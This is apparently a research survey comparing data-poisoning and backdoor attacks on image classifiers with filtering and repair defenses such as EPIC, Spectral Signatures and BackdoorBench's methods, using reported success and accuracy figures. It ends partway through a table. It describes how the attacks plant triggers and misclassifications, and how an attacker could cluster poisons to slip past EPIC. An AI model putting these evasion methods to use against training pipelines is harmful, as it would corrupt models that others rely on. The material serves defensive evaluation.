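For transfer learning on CIFAR-10, the victim network pre-trains on CIFAR-100 and then trains on the first 250 photos of each class, with 25 poisons among the 2,500. The attacker has access to a ResNet-18, and the white-box score comes from that network. The black-box score is the average over two networks the attacker hasn't seen, a VGG11 and a MobileNetV2. From-scratch training uses the full CIFAR-10 training set with 500 poisons, and the score is the average over one network of each type.

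TinyImageNet, a set of small photos in 200 classes, is the harder dataset. Both training settings use 250 poisoned images. For transfer learning, the networks pre-train on the first 100 classes and then train on the other 100. From-scratch training uses all 100,000 images and runs only 25 trials, because each one trains a network from the beginning.

The benchmark adds two newer attacks. Bullseye Polytope refines Convex Polytope by placing the target near the centre of the surrounding poisons, which makes the attack less sensitive to small differences between networks. Witches' Brew uses gradients, altering the poisons until the weight changes they cause in training point in the same direction as the changes that would make the network misclassify the target. Ordinary training on the poisons then pushes the network towards that mistake, without needing a frozen network.

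| Success rate (%) | CIFAR-10 transfer, white-box | CIFAR-10 transfer, black-box | CIFAR-10 from scratch | TinyImageNet transfer, white-box | TinyImageNet transfer, black-box | TinyImageNet from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 22.0 | 7.0 | 1.33 | 49.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Convex Polytope | 33.0 | 7.0 | 0.67 | 14.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85.0 | 8.5 | 2.33 | 100.0 | 10.5 | 44.0 |
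| Witches' Brew | not run | not run | 26.0 | not run | not run | 32.0 |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | 5.0 | 6.5 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | 10.0 | 9.5 | 2.67 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Only Bullseye Polytope in the white-box transfer tests succeeds often enough to be a demanding test of a filter. All black-box success rates are below 11%, and every attack except Witches' Brew fails when models are trained from scratch on CIFAR-10.

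The 26% for Witches' Brew is an average of three results. On the benchmark's website, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues list 45% for ResNet-18, 25% for MobileNetV2 and 8% for VGG11. The attacker had prepared the poisons on a ResNet-18, so 45% is the score for an attacker who guessed the type of network correctly. An evaluator who tests a filter on a VGG11 would start from 8%, which leaves little room to show any benefit. The attack's own paper, *Witches' Brew* (2020), reports 90% on CIFAR-10 with the same 1% budget but a pixel limit of 16.

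Some of the lowest scores may come from ordinary classification errors rather than poisoning. The benchmark's transfer-learned networks classify 75% to 80% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. If their errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, they would put a random target in the attacker's class 2% to 3% of the time without any poison. Clean-Label Backdoor's 5% in the white-box test is not far above that.

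Some of the published figures also disagree. A fuller table in the paper's appendix gives lower CIFAR-10 transfer rates for four attacks, such as 16% instead of 22% for Feature Collision and 2% instead of 10% for Hidden Trigger Backdoor. The dataset-size experiment and the website match the higher figures. The website lists Feature Collision's black-box score on TinyImageNet as 32%, but both of the paper's tables list it as 2%.

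### What the protocol leaves out

The benchmark measures attacks against networks with no defense, so an attack with a high score may still be easy to filter. The pixel limit keeps poisons hard for a person to see but doesn't make them hard for software to detect. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that evading automated detection may matter more in many settings, and they name attacks that evade defenses as an area for future research, citing Koh and colleagues.

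The test covers only attacks that try to get a chosen image classified as a chosen class. It leaves out availability poisoning and attacks with several targets at once. Attacks with several targets are harder, and *Witches' Brew* reports that average success dropped from 90% to 36% when four targets shared the same 1% budget. The test also uses small images. On a dataset with 1,000 classes, poisoning a tenth of one class would amount to 0.01% of the data, far below the shares that most papers test.

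Keeping the network secret protects a developer less than the main table suggests, because the black-box scores are for an attacker who prepares the poisons on a single network. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) describes preparing them on 18 networks of six types, so that the poisons also work on types the attacker hasn't seen. Schwarzschild and colleagues tried this with the two older attacks in their test, using several types of network. With 250 poisons among the 2,500 images, Feature Collision's black-box success rose from 17% to 69%, and Convex Polytope's from 5% to 37%.

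That experiment also undercuts a claim repeated in the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), that Convex Polytope far outperforms Feature Collision in black-box settings and succeeds 50% of the time with 1% of the data poisoned. Under the benchmark's rules, both attacks succeeded 7% of the time with the same 1% poisoned. When both could use several networks, they performed about equally with 50 poisons, and Feature Collision did much better with 250.

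### Later papers that use the benchmark

Researchers still use the benchmark, for defenses as well as attacks, but they usually change it.

*Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) adapts the benchmark to test a defense that adds noise to every training image and then cleans it with an image-generating model. Without the defense, the white-box success rates for transfer learning were 69% for Feature Collision and 12% for Convex Polytope, the reverse of the benchmark's order. Clean-Label Backdoor succeeded in 1% of trials and Hidden Trigger Backdoor in 7%. Hong and colleagues report that their defense reduces the success of seven attacks to between 0% and 16%, but three of the five attacks in these tests were already below 16% without it. The most meaningful evidence for the defense is the drop in Bullseye Polytope's success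 rate from 100%.

In *SAGE*, the most recent paper to follow the standard test, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) evaluate a filter that compares training images with a few that an expert has already checked. They ran 20 trials per setting instead of 100, put 500 poisons into CIFAR-10 for transfer learning as well as from-scratch training, and added pixel limits of 16 and 22.

| Undefended success on CIFAR-10 in *SAGE* | Limit 8 | Limit 16 | Limit 22 |
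|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision (transfer) | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| Bullseye Polytope (transfer) | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Witches' Brew (from scratch) | 75% | 95% | 100% |

At the benchmark's pixel limit of 8, Witches' Brew succeeded in 75% of trials on a ResNet-18, compared with the 45% that Schwarzschild and colleagues had measured. The success rate before filtering can therefore differ substantially between two papers, even when they use the same attack, network type, poison count and pixel limit. Feature Collision's 15% success rate is 3 successes in 20 trials, so a filter that reduces it to zero has stopped three attacks. Han and colleagues caution readers to judge those results against the low starting rate.

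They also tested four newer clean-label backdoors, each with its inventors' settings and 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. All four succeeded on 90% to 94% of triggered test images. The low backdoor scores in the 2021 benchmark are therefore a poor guide to how well such attacks work now, and that benchmark's two backdoors are an easy test for a filter.

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* uses the benchmark's attacks to criticise its random choice of targets. The researchers ran Witches' Brew on 100 airplane photos, aiming each at all nine other classes, with eight training runs for each pairing of photo and class. The attack succeeded in 79% of runs on average, but 59% of the pairings succeeded in every run and 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of runs.

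The researchers could partly predict which images would resist the attack. They trained networks on clean data 100 times and recorded how often each test image was classified correctly during training. Among airplanes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 images classified correctly most often and 94% of the time on the 50 classified correctly least often. This prediction method failed on TinyImageNet, where the images classified correctly least often were often harder to attack, perhaps because the networks had too few examples per class to learn steadily.

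The researchers recommend that evaluators report an attack's success on the images that are hardest to poison. That would show what a strong attack can do, but it would leave a filter with fewer successful attacks to prevent. Easily poisoned images are a harder test for a filter, because the attack may still work with the few poisons that the filter misses. When the researchers cut the poison budget for photos of dogs from 1% to 0.1%, success fell from 96% to 26% on the resistant images, but only from 99% to 66% on the vulnerable ones.

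## Filters compared on CIFAR-10: clean accuracy against attack success

Witches' Brew, the gradient-matching attack, was the only attack in the standard benchmark that often succeeded against CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch. Two papers tested the older filters against it on a ResNet-18. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) compares them with a new defense that changes the training procedure, and *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) compares them with a new filter called EPIC (Effective Poison Identification). Each paper found that its own method performed best.

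### The defended results

The 2021 experiments allowed pixel changes of up to 16, and with no defense, Witches' Brew succeeded in 90% of 20 trials. The researchers told the filters exactly how many examples were poisoned, which a real defender would not know. They report that their own defense still protected much better than the filters, but they show the filters' from-scratch results only as points on a graph.

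Yang and colleagues compared the defenses on 100 poisoned copies of CIFAR-10 that the attack's designers had released. Each copy had one target image and 500 photos altered by at most 8 per pixel. They trained the network for either 200 epochs (passes through the data), as in the benchmark, or 40, a shorter schedule taken from the 2021 paper because some defenses are slow.

Two of the defenses in the table below remove no data. Differentially private training caps the size of the gradient at each step and adds random noise, which limits how much a few examples can affect the model. Adversarial poisoning, the defense from the 2021 paper, turns some images in each training batch into poisons aimed at other images in the batch, then trains the network to classify those other images correctly anyway. The number after its name is the share of the batch that becomes poison, and the number after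 EPIC is the share of the data that the filter picks as reference points.

| Defense | Attack success, 40 epochs | Clean accuracy, 40 epochs | Attack success, 200 epochs | Clean accuracy, 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 92.48% | 45% | 94.95% |
| DeepKNN | 21% | 91.86% | not run | not run |
| Spectral Signatures | 17% | 90.13% | 10% | 92.99% |
| Activation Clustering | 9% | 84.20% | 11% | 90.88% |
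| EPIC-0.1 | 2.7% | 90.92% | 2.3% | 92.50% |
| EPIC-0.2 | 1.3% | 88.95% | 1.0% | 89.71% |
| EPIC-0.3 | 1.0% | 87.03% | 0.7% | 87.05% |
| Differentially private training | 2% | 70.34% | 2% | 80.71% |
| Adversarial poisoning-0.25 | 4% | 91.48% | not run | not run |
| Adversarial poisoning-0.5 | 1% | 90.67% | not run | not run |
| Adversarial poisoning-0.75 | 0% | 87.97% | not run | not run |

At 40 epochs, the older filters that stopped more attacks also lowered accuracy more. DeepKNN, the neighbour-based filter, stopped 4 of the 25 successful attacks and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. Spectral Signatures stopped 8 and lowered it by 2.4 points. Activation Clustering stopped 16 and lowered it by 8.3 points, about half a point for each attack stopped.

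EPIC-0.1 stopped about 22 attacks in 100 and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points. The stronger versions of EPIC are a poor tradeoff, because moving from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered accuracy by almost 4 more points and stopped fewer than two more attacks in 100.

At 40 epochs, adversarial poisoning at strength 0.5 beat EPIC-0.2 on both measures, with 1% attack success and 90.67% accuracy. Yang and colleagues concede that adversarial poisoning can offer an equally good tradeoff between the two, but point to its longer running time. It took about two hours at strength 0.5, compared with 22 minutes for EPIC-0.1 and 15 minutes for training with no defense. DeepKNN took nearly two and a half hours.

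A loss of two or three points of accuracy also matters more than it sounds when a network is usually right. At 200 epochs, EPIC-0.1 raised the error rate from 5.05% to 7.50%, or 245 more mistakes per 10,000 images, while each of these attacks aims to change the classification of one image. Accepting this loss of accuracy makes sense only if the target matters a great deal or an attack is likely, and accuracy tables don't measure either.

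### Forty epochs or two hundred

The ranking of the older filters depends on how long the model is trained. After 40 epochs, Spectral Signatures left 17 of the 25 successful attacks working, while Activation Clustering left 9. After 200 epochs, the undefended attack succeeded 45% of the time. Spectral Signatures cut that to 10%, lost less than 2 points of accuracy, and beat Activation Clustering on both measures.

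Yang and colleagues warn that a defense that works for 40 epochs may fail with longer training because the attack grows stronger, but their results don't show this for the filters. With longer training, the attack success rate fell from 17% to 10% under Spectral Signatures and barely changed under Activation Clustering. This may be because the filters score images with a trained network, and longer training may help that network separate poisons from clean images more clearly.

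Yang and colleagues left DeepKNN and adversarial poisoning out of the 200-epoch comparison because of their running time, so EPIC's strongest rival has no result on the schedule that a developer would more likely use. Their claim that EPIC needs almost no extra time is also generous, since EPIC-0.1 took 110 minutes at 200 epochs and undefended training took 78.

EPIC also reduced the benefit of training for longer. The undefended network gained about 2.5 points of accuracy between 40 and 200 epochs, EPIC-0.1 gained 1.6, and EPIC-0.3 gained almost nothing.

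### How EPIC works

Unlike filters that score the data once and then retrain, EPIC removes images while the network is training, in these steps:

1. The network trains on all the data for a warm-up period. Yang and colleagues used 10 epochs for EPIC-0.1, 20 for EPIC-0.2 and 30 for EPIC-0.3.
2. EPIC computes a gradient for each image. To save time, it uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of the network's last layer, which captures most of the difference between images.
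3. Within each class, EPIC picks a set of medoids, the images whose gradients best represent the others. EPIC-0.1 picks 10% of the images.
4. It assigns every image to the nearest medoid in its class and drops any medoid that has no image assigned to it except itself.
5. The network trains on the remaining images for a few more epochs, and EPIC repeats steps 2 to 4. The interval was 2 epochs in the 40-epoch runs and 10 in the 200-epoch runs.

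In step 3, the aim is to find the set S of medoids that minimises

Σᵢ min over j in S of ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖

where gᵢ is the gradient of image i. The sum adds up each image's distance to its closest medoid. Finding the best set exactly is computationally hard, so EPIC adds medoids one at a time, choosing at each step the image that helps most.

In a class of 5,000 photos, EPIC-0.1 would start with 500 medoids, each representing ten photos on average. A photo with an ordinary gradient has many others near it, but one whose gradient is far from all the others may become a medoid that represents only itself. The defender chooses the number of medoids but not the number of images to remove. With more medoids, each represents fewer images, so more clean images represent only themselves, which is consistent with the accuracy that EPIC-0.2 and EPIC-0.3 lose.

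Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far EPIC can disturb training. Under their assumptions, the training loss after t steps is at most

(1 − ημ)ᵗ L₀ + ρ(2G − ρ)/(2μ)

L₀ is the starting loss, η the learning rate, G the largest gradient size during training, and ρ the largest change in gradient size caused by dropping images. The constant μ expresses the assumption that the gradient stays large as long as the loss is large. If dropping images barely changes the gradient, ρ is small and the second term is close to zero. The bound applies to training loss, so it doesn't guarantee test accuracy or protection from the attack.

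### The few poisons that matter

EPIC is based on the finding that most poisons in a from-scratch attack are ineffective. Yang and colleagues tested combinations of the 500 poisons to find the "effective poisons", the smallest group that could make the attack succeed by itself and whose removal would make it fail. Only 8% of the poisons, or about 40 images, were effective in from-scratch training, compared with around 90% in transfer learning with Bullseye Polytope.

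Poisons have to match the gradient that would make the network misclassify the target, and the gap comes from how many weights that gradient covers. In from-scratch training, it covers every weight in the network, and few photos can match it within the pixel limit. In transfer learning, it covers only the last layer, so most photos can.

An effective poison's gradient starts out similar to those of its own class and moves towards the target's as the network trains. Each poison starts from a different photo and its gradient changes differently, so the effective poisons become isolated from their class and from one another. In a 200-epoch run, most were isolated by epoch 10 and most of the rest by epoch 20.

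This also makes the true positive rate a poor measure of a filter's effectiveness in from-scratch training. A filter could catch 90% of the 500 poisons and still fail because it missed the 40 or so that the attack depends on, while one that caught only those 40 would stop the attack with a true positive rate of 8%.

Yang and colleagues compared EPIC with simpler rules that drop the images with the highest loss, or the images the network is least confident about. At every threshold they tried, those rules discarded more clean images than EPIC and still missed effective poisons. Some effective poisons lay inside the attacker's class, some inside the target's class and some on the boundary, and their positions changed during training. Many clean images also have a high loss just because they are hard to recognise.

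*Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022), a later paper by the same three researchers, is compatible with this, even though it reports that effective poisons create small regions of high training loss. The paper compares a poison with slightly altered versions of the same photo, while a filter compares it with other photos. A poison can have a higher loss than its near copies and still have a lower loss than a blurry clean photo of a bird.

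An attacker who knows about EPIC would try to give the effective poisons similar gradients. Two such poisons could share a medoid, and EPIC would then keep both. Koh and colleagues had already evaded other anomaly detectors by clustering poisons together. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the possibility but argue that steering several poisons along the same path throughout training would take too much computation and might weaken the attack. They leave open whether carefully chosen starting images could make it work. Their results therefore show how EPIC performs against attacks that were not designed to evade it.

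### Transfer learning and fine-tuning

EPIC's accuracy cost disappears in the tests that start from a pre-trained network.

| Attack and training | Undefended success | Undefended accuracy | Success with EPIC | Accuracy with EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witches' Brew, from scratch | 45% | 94.95% | 1% | 90.26% |
| Bullseye Polytope, transfer learning | 86% | 94.69% | 1% | 94.80% |
| Feature Collision, transfer learning | 40% | 94.68% | 0% | 94.81% |
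| Bullseye Polytope, fine-tuning | 80% | 92.24% | 0% | 92.38% |

The from-scratch row comes from a summary table in the paper, and its 90.26% accuracy doesn't match the accuracy of any of the three EPIC versions in the longer comparison. The Feature Collision test had no hard pixel limit because the attack is too weak with one.

Filtering likely protected the model without lowering clean accuracy because the network had already learned good features. In transfer learning only the last layer trains, and it needs few examples when the features already suit the task. Dropping images in from-scratch training leaves the whole network with less data to learn from.

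Older filters do well in transfer learning too. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* tested Bullseye Polytope using 500 poisons and a pixel limit of 16, with 20 trials per defense.

| Defense | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.97% |
| DeepKNN | 75% | 91.94% |
| Activation Clustering | 0% | 91.34% |
| Spectral Signatures | 0% | 92.09% |
| Differentially private training, strongest noise | 85% | 69.78% |
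| Adversarial poisoning-0.5 | 70% | 89.83% |
| Adversarial poisoning-0.75 | 10% | 88.64% |

Spectral Signatures stopped every attack without reducing accuracy, and the paper's own defense did worse. The researchers explain that this setting is ideal for filters because so many poisons gather around the target's features, and hard for defenses that change training because only one layer is left to train.

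DeepKNN did badly even here, although its inventors reported catching nearly all the poisons from two earlier attacks. With 500 poisons crowded around one target, many of a poison's nearest neighbours may be other poisons with the same label, so the labels appear to agree. DeepKNN has a different problem in from-scratch training. The 2021 paper's plots show that Witches' Brew poisons cluster on the far side of their own class from the target, rather than among images of another class, so their labels match those around them.

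### A pixel limit of 16

Yang and colleagues repeated the 40-epoch from-scratch test with 20 new datasets and a pixel limit of 16, but did not include the older filters. Liu and colleagues tested some of those filters on their own 20 datasets, with 80 epochs of training. They also propose Friendly Noise, a defense that alters photos instead of removing them. It adds to each photo the largest disturbance that leaves the network's prediction roughly unchanged, plus fresh random noise at each pass. The table lists the version that uses Bernoulli noise, which moves every pixel up or down by a fixed amount.

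| Defense | Yang and colleagues, 40 epochs: success | Accuracy | Liu and colleagues, 80 epochs: success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 92.01% | 75% | 93.50% |
| DeepKNN | not run | not run | 75% | 93.72% |
| Activation Clustering | not run | not run | 45% | 87.69% |
| EPIC-0.1 | 10% | 91.15% | 0% | 90.04% |
| EPIC-0.2 | 0% | 89.07% | not run | not run |
| Adversarial poisoning-0.25 | 35% | 91.21% | 15% | 93.27% |
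| Adversarial poisoning-0.5 | 10% | 90.58% | 10% | 92.83% |
| Adversarial poisoning-0.75 | 0% | 87.97% | 0% | 91.29% |
| Friendly Noise | not run | not run | 0% | 91.52% |

The looser limit makes the attack much stronger, and the older filters defend poorly against it. DeepKNN stopped none of the attacks, and Activation Clustering left 9 of 20 working and lowered accuracy by nearly 6 points. EPIC still worked, and in the 40-epoch column it was slightly better than adversarial poisoning. With either EPIC-0.1 or adversarial poisoning-0.5, 10% of attacks succeeded, but accuracy was 0.6 points higher with EPIC.

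At 80 epochs that order reversed. EPIC-0.1 and adversarial poisoning-0.75 both stopped every attack, but the network trained with adversarial poisoning was 1.3 points more accurate. EPIC was still faster, taking 48 minutes against four and a half hours. EPIC-0.1 was less accurate after 80 epochs than after 40, perhaps because Liu and colleagues warmed up for 5 epochs and dropped images after every epoch, whereas the original EPIC-0.1 warmed up for 10 and dropped images every second epoch.

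The undefended rate was also lower with longer training here (75% against 90%), whereas with the limit of 8 it was higher. The difference is 3 attacks out of 20, on different datasets, so it is weak evidence against the claim that longer training strengthens the attack, but still a reason not to treat that claim as a rule.

### The same filters against backdoors

Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering were designed to find backdoors, and two of the papers also report how these defenses perform against backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues list results for Sleeper Agent, a clean-label backdoor that uses gradient matching, with 40 epochs of training and a pixel limit of 16. The 2021 paper tests a visible 4-by-4-pixel patch, either random noise or a shrunken Firefox logo, on 5% of the training photos. Each cell gives attack success, then clean accuracy.

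| Defense | Sleeper Agent | Noise patch | Logo patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.48% / 91.56% | 69.89% / 91.77% | 79.68% / 91.67% |
| Spectral Signatures | 37.17% / 89.94% | 68.62% / 77.31% | 83.93% / 77.42% |
| Activation Clustering | 15.17% / 72.38% | 79.72% / 81.06% | 86.84% / 80.43% |
| DeepKNN | not run | 73.34% / 91.27% | 76.96% / 90.97% |
| EPIC-0.1 | 23.93% / 89.56% | not run | not run |
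| EPIC-0.2 | 9.10% / 86.21% | not run | not run |

Against Sleeper Agent, the filters lowered both attack success and clean accuracy, much as they did against Witches' Brew. Activation Clustering reduced attack success to 15% but lowered accuracy by 19 points, while EPIC-0.2 reduced attack success to 9% and lowered accuracy by about 5 points. Using 20 datasets and the 200-epoch schedule, Yang and colleagues measured a drop in attack success from 78.54% to 11.55% and a drop in accuracy from 94.42% to 88.28%.

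The patch results are much worse. In most cases the attack worked at least as well after filtering as before, and two of the filters lowered accuracy by more than 10 points. The high share of poison may explain this. The attacker patches photos from a single class, so 5% of CIFAR-10 would be 2,500 photos, half of that class. The guarantee behind Spectral Signatures holds only when less than half of the class is poisoned, because with equal groups neither one is the outlier. The researchers also set the filter to remove 1.5 times the number of poisons. If it removed that many photos from every class, only 12,500 of the 50,000 would remain, which could explain the accuracy of 77%.

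### When other researchers run EPIC

The most detailed re-run comes from a competing defense, *PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which uses image-generating models to make every training photo look more like a natural photo, removing small alterations. The paper compares this method with EPIC, Friendly Noise and JPEG compression of the training photos. The table shows PureGen's energy-based version, which adjusts each photo to improve a network's score of how natural it looks. Each cell gives attack success, then clean accuracy.

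| Test | No defense | EPIC | Friendly Noise | JPEG | PureGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witches' Brew, from scratch | 44% / 94.84% | 10% / 85.14% | 0% / 91.15% | 0% / 90.00% | 1% / 92.98% |
| Narcissus, from scratch | 43.95% / 94.89% | 27.31% / 82.20% | 8.32% / 91.01% | 1.78% / 92.94% | 1.39% / 92.92% |
| Bullseye Polytope, fine-tuning | 46% / 89.84% | 42% / 81.95% | 8% / 87.82% | 0% / 90.40% | 0% / 87.52% |
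| Bullseye Polytope, transfer from CIFAR-100 | 98% / 70.09% | 63% / 60.86% | 19% / 60.90% | 8% / 50.42% | 6% / 64.98% |
| Witches' Brew, TinyImageNet from scratch | 26% / 65.20% | 18% / 60.55% | 2% / 42.74% | 10% / 60.01% | 2% / 63.27% |

EPIC did far worse in this re-run than in its designers' own tests. Against Witches' Brew, with models trained from scratch, it lowered accuracy by almost 10 points, and 10% of attacks still succeeded. Yang and colleagues had measured 2.3% attack success and an accuracy loss of about 2.5 points with EPIC-0.1. Even their most aggressive version, EPIC-0.3, reached 87% accuracy, compared with 85% in the re-run.

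Like anyone who publishes a new defense, Bhat and colleagues have an incentive to make theirs look better than its rivals. But their undefended results are almost identical to those of Yang and colleagues, and their Friendly Noise results closely match its designers' own figures (0% attack success and about 91.5% accuracy). A generally unfair test would probably have hurt Friendly Noise too. EPIC may simply be more sensitive to its settings.

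Other researchers have run EPIC with quite different settings. *Mendata* (2023) cites the advice of EPIC's designers and lists settings of 1, 5 and 0.2, which appear to be the drop interval, the warm-up in epochs and the share of medoids. In the original experiments, EPIC-0.2 warmed up for 20 epochs. Van, Carey and Wu (2023), who propose another noise-based defense in *HINT*, object that choosing good settings for a filter takes heavy computation. A real defender also can't tune a filter against an attack they don't know is there.

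The re-run also contradicts the finding that EPIC doesn't reduce accuracy when training starts from a pre-trained network. In fine-tuning, EPIC stopped almost no attacks and lowered accuracy by about 8 points. When the network had pre-trained on CIFAR-100, the attack success rate stayed at 63% and accuracy fell by 9 points. That result fits the idea that EPIC lost little accuracy in earlier transfer tests because the frozen features already suited CIFAR-10. With less suitable features, the last layer has more to learn from the photos that EPIC removes.

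Narcissus is a clean-label backdoor attack that needs little knowledge of the training set. Bhat and colleagues ran it once for each of the ten classes, and the averages hide how badly EPIC did against it. For the class where the attack worked best, it succeeded on 93.59% of triggered images with no defense and 84.71% with EPIC, so EPIC would make little difference to an attacker who can choose the class. Friendly Noise also did badly on one class, where the attack succeeded on 83.03% of triggered images.

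JPEG compression beat EPIC on both clean accuracy and attack success in every CIFAR-10 test that trained the network from scratch, even though it needs no warm-up, gradients or guess at the amount of poison. But JPEG is not a general solution. On CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes, Narcissus still had a 92.12% success rate after compression in the class where it worked best, compared with 90.79% with no defense.

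Bhat and colleagues confirmed EPIC's speed. Training one classifier took them 3,650 seconds with EPIC, 3,690 with no defense and 11,502 with Friendly Noise. Under a training recipe that reaches 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in ten epochs, EPIC reduced the success of Narcissus from 76.39% to 10.58%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.95% to 24.88%. The short schedule leaves little time for a warm-up, and the filter may have discarded clean images before the network had learned to recognise them.

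*PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) tests a defense that rebuilds each photo from a fixed set of learned image parts, and reports 0% success for Witches' Brew with 92.80% accuracy. It also lists weak results for EPIC, but its figures for EPIC and the undefended network match those in *PureGen* down to the standard deviations, and several researchers worked on both papers. The EPIC figures therefore almost certainly come from the 2024 experiments and add no new evidence about the filter.

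## BackdoorBench: many attacks, defenses and poisoning ratios

EPIC did well in its designers' tests and badly in a competitor's, so a filter's score depends partly on who runs it and with what settings. BackdoorBench is a public code library that runs backdoor attacks and defenses under one set of rules. Its first version, released in 2022, had eight attacks and nine defenses. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) expanded it to 20 attacks and 32 defenses. They report 11,492 attack-defense pairings across five poisoning ratios (the share of training data that is poisoned), four networks and four datasets.

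### How a pairing works

Each pairing of an attack and a defense starts from a clean dataset. For attacks that change only the data, the code adds a trigger to 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 10% of the training photos. Unless the attack is clean-label, the code also changes the labels of those photos to the target class, which is always the first class in the dataset (airplane in CIFAR-10). The code then trains a network from scratch on the poisoned data. The defender receives the poisoned data, the backdoored network or both, and the code measures the model the defense produces.

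Wu, Chen and colleagues report in *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”* (2022) that they trained for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 with the same optimizer and ran each pairing once with the same random seed. They kept each method's settings the same throughout, using values from the method's own paper where it suggested them. Otherwise, they searched for values that roughly reproduced a published result.

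The 2022 version reports 8,000 combinations of eight attacks, nine defenses plus no defense, five poisoning ratios, five networks and four datasets. The 2024 grid has 12 attacks and 16 defenses, which would make 15,360 combinations, but about a quarter are missing. Some of these are impossible because a clean-label attack poisons only images of the target class, and 10% of a dataset with 100 classes is ten times as many images as one class holds.

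### Which defenses filter the data

Four of the nine defenses in the 2022 version try to separate poisoned photos from clean ones:

- Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures remove suspicious photos and retrain.
- Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) relies on the observation that networks often learn backdoors faster than ordinary classes. It sets aside the 1% of photos whose loss falls fastest early in training, and later trains the network to get those photos wrong.
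- Decoupling-based Backdoor Defense (DBD) first learns features without using any labels, so that the trigger cannot be tied to a class. It then treats photos with a high loss as suspect and discards their labels but keeps the images.

The other five defenses repair the trained network. Fine-tuning continues training on clean photos, and Fine-Pruning does the same after deleting neurons that clean photos do not activate. Neural Attention Distillation uses a fine-tuned copy of the network as a teacher. Neural Cleanse searches for a small trigger and removes its effect if it finds one. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) deletes the neurons that react most to small changes in their weights.

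The defenses in the 2024 version are harder to sort. Its table puts Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures in the "post-training" group alongside the repair methods, presumably because both need a trained network, but its text discusses Activation Clustering among methods that act before training. By function, 11 of the 32 defenses filter or separate training data, 15 inspect or repair a network, and six check inputs when the model is in use. Wu and colleagues analyse how the poisoning ratio affects 15 defenses, but they leave out all five detectors that the table places before training (SCAn, Beatrix, SPECTRE, AGPD and a version of STRIP).

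### Filters at three poisoned shares

The table gives the 2022 results for the four data-separating defenses on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Each cell lists attack success, then clean accuracy, in percent. BadNets adds a white 3-by-3-pixel square to the photo. Blended mixes a faint Hello Kitty picture into the whole photo. SIG adds a wave pattern to photos of the target class and keeps their labels. SSBA hides a different faint pattern in each photo.

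| Attack and poisoned share | No defense | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | ABL | DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 0.1% | 1.2 / 93.6 | 1.4 / 90.0 | 1.0 / 93.0 | 2.0 / 81.4 | 4.9 / 71.6 |
| BadNets, 1% | 74.7 / 93.1 | 27.2 / 88.9 | 74.2 / 92.6 | 53.2 / 72.8 | 3.0 / 78.1 |
| BadNets, 10% | 95.0 / 91.3 | 86.2 / 88.8 | 92.4 / 90.0 | 0.0 / 83.3 | 1.3 / 89.7 |
| Blended, 0.1% | 56.1 / 93.8 | 41.4 / 89.6 | 51.2 / 93.1 | 12.1 / 68.0 | 0.0 / 78.5 |
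| Blended, 1% | 94.9 / 93.8 | 86.1 / 89.8 | 93.3 / 93.3 | 0.2 / 66.3 | 8.0 / 70.2 |
| Blended, 10% | 99.9 / 93.5 | 99.7 / 88.5 | 99.8 / 90.4 | 0.7 / 77.3 | 100.0 / 69.9 |
| SIG, 0.1% | 41.3 / 93.7 | 40.1 / 89.6 | 41.3 / 93.2 | 13.5 / 62.4 | 0.1 / 74.8 |
| SIG, 1% | 83.4 / 93.8 | 74.8 / 90.0 | 85.9 / 93.1 | 0.0 / 64.3 | 67.8 / 75.0 |
| SIG, 10% | 98.3 / 84.5 | 94.6 / 82.4 | 92.3 / 83.0 | 0.0 / 57.8 | 100.0 / 60.7 |
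| SSBA, 0.1% | 1.6 / 93.9 | 2.3 / 90.0 | 1.8 / 93.4 | 6.2 / 81.0 | 4.4 / 73.4 |
| SSBA, 1% | 73.4 / 93.4 | 27.9 / 89.6 | 54.8 / 92.7 | 56.3 / 83.1 | 1.1 / 78.5 |
| SSBA, 10% | 97.9 / 92.9 | 96.2 / 90.0 | 90.5 / 89.6 | 0.0 / 80.8 | 99.5 / 63.5 |

At the lowest poisoning ratio, the attacker poisons only 50 photos, and BadNets and SSBA fail even without a defense. Those rows therefore measure only how much the defenses reduce accuracy. Activation Clustering loses almost 4 points and DBD loses more than 20. Blended, however, succeeds on more than half of triggered photos with 50 poisons.

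Activation Clustering helps most at a poisoning ratio of around 1%, where it cuts the success of BadNets and SSBA by well over half. Spectral Signatures reduces accuracy less but removes little. ABL and DBD stop far more attacks, but clean accuracy falls to between 58% and 83% in most rows, which few developers would accept. DBD is trained without labels for only 100 epochs in these runs, which may be too few.

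### Filtering compared with repair

Averaging the 2022 results over the six attacks that change only the data gives a fairer comparison between the two groups. These attacks are the four above plus Label Consistent, a clean-label attack, and LF, which uses a smooth trigger. The network is again a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

| Defense | Group | Success / accuracy at 1% | Success / accuracy at 5% |
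|---|---|---|---|
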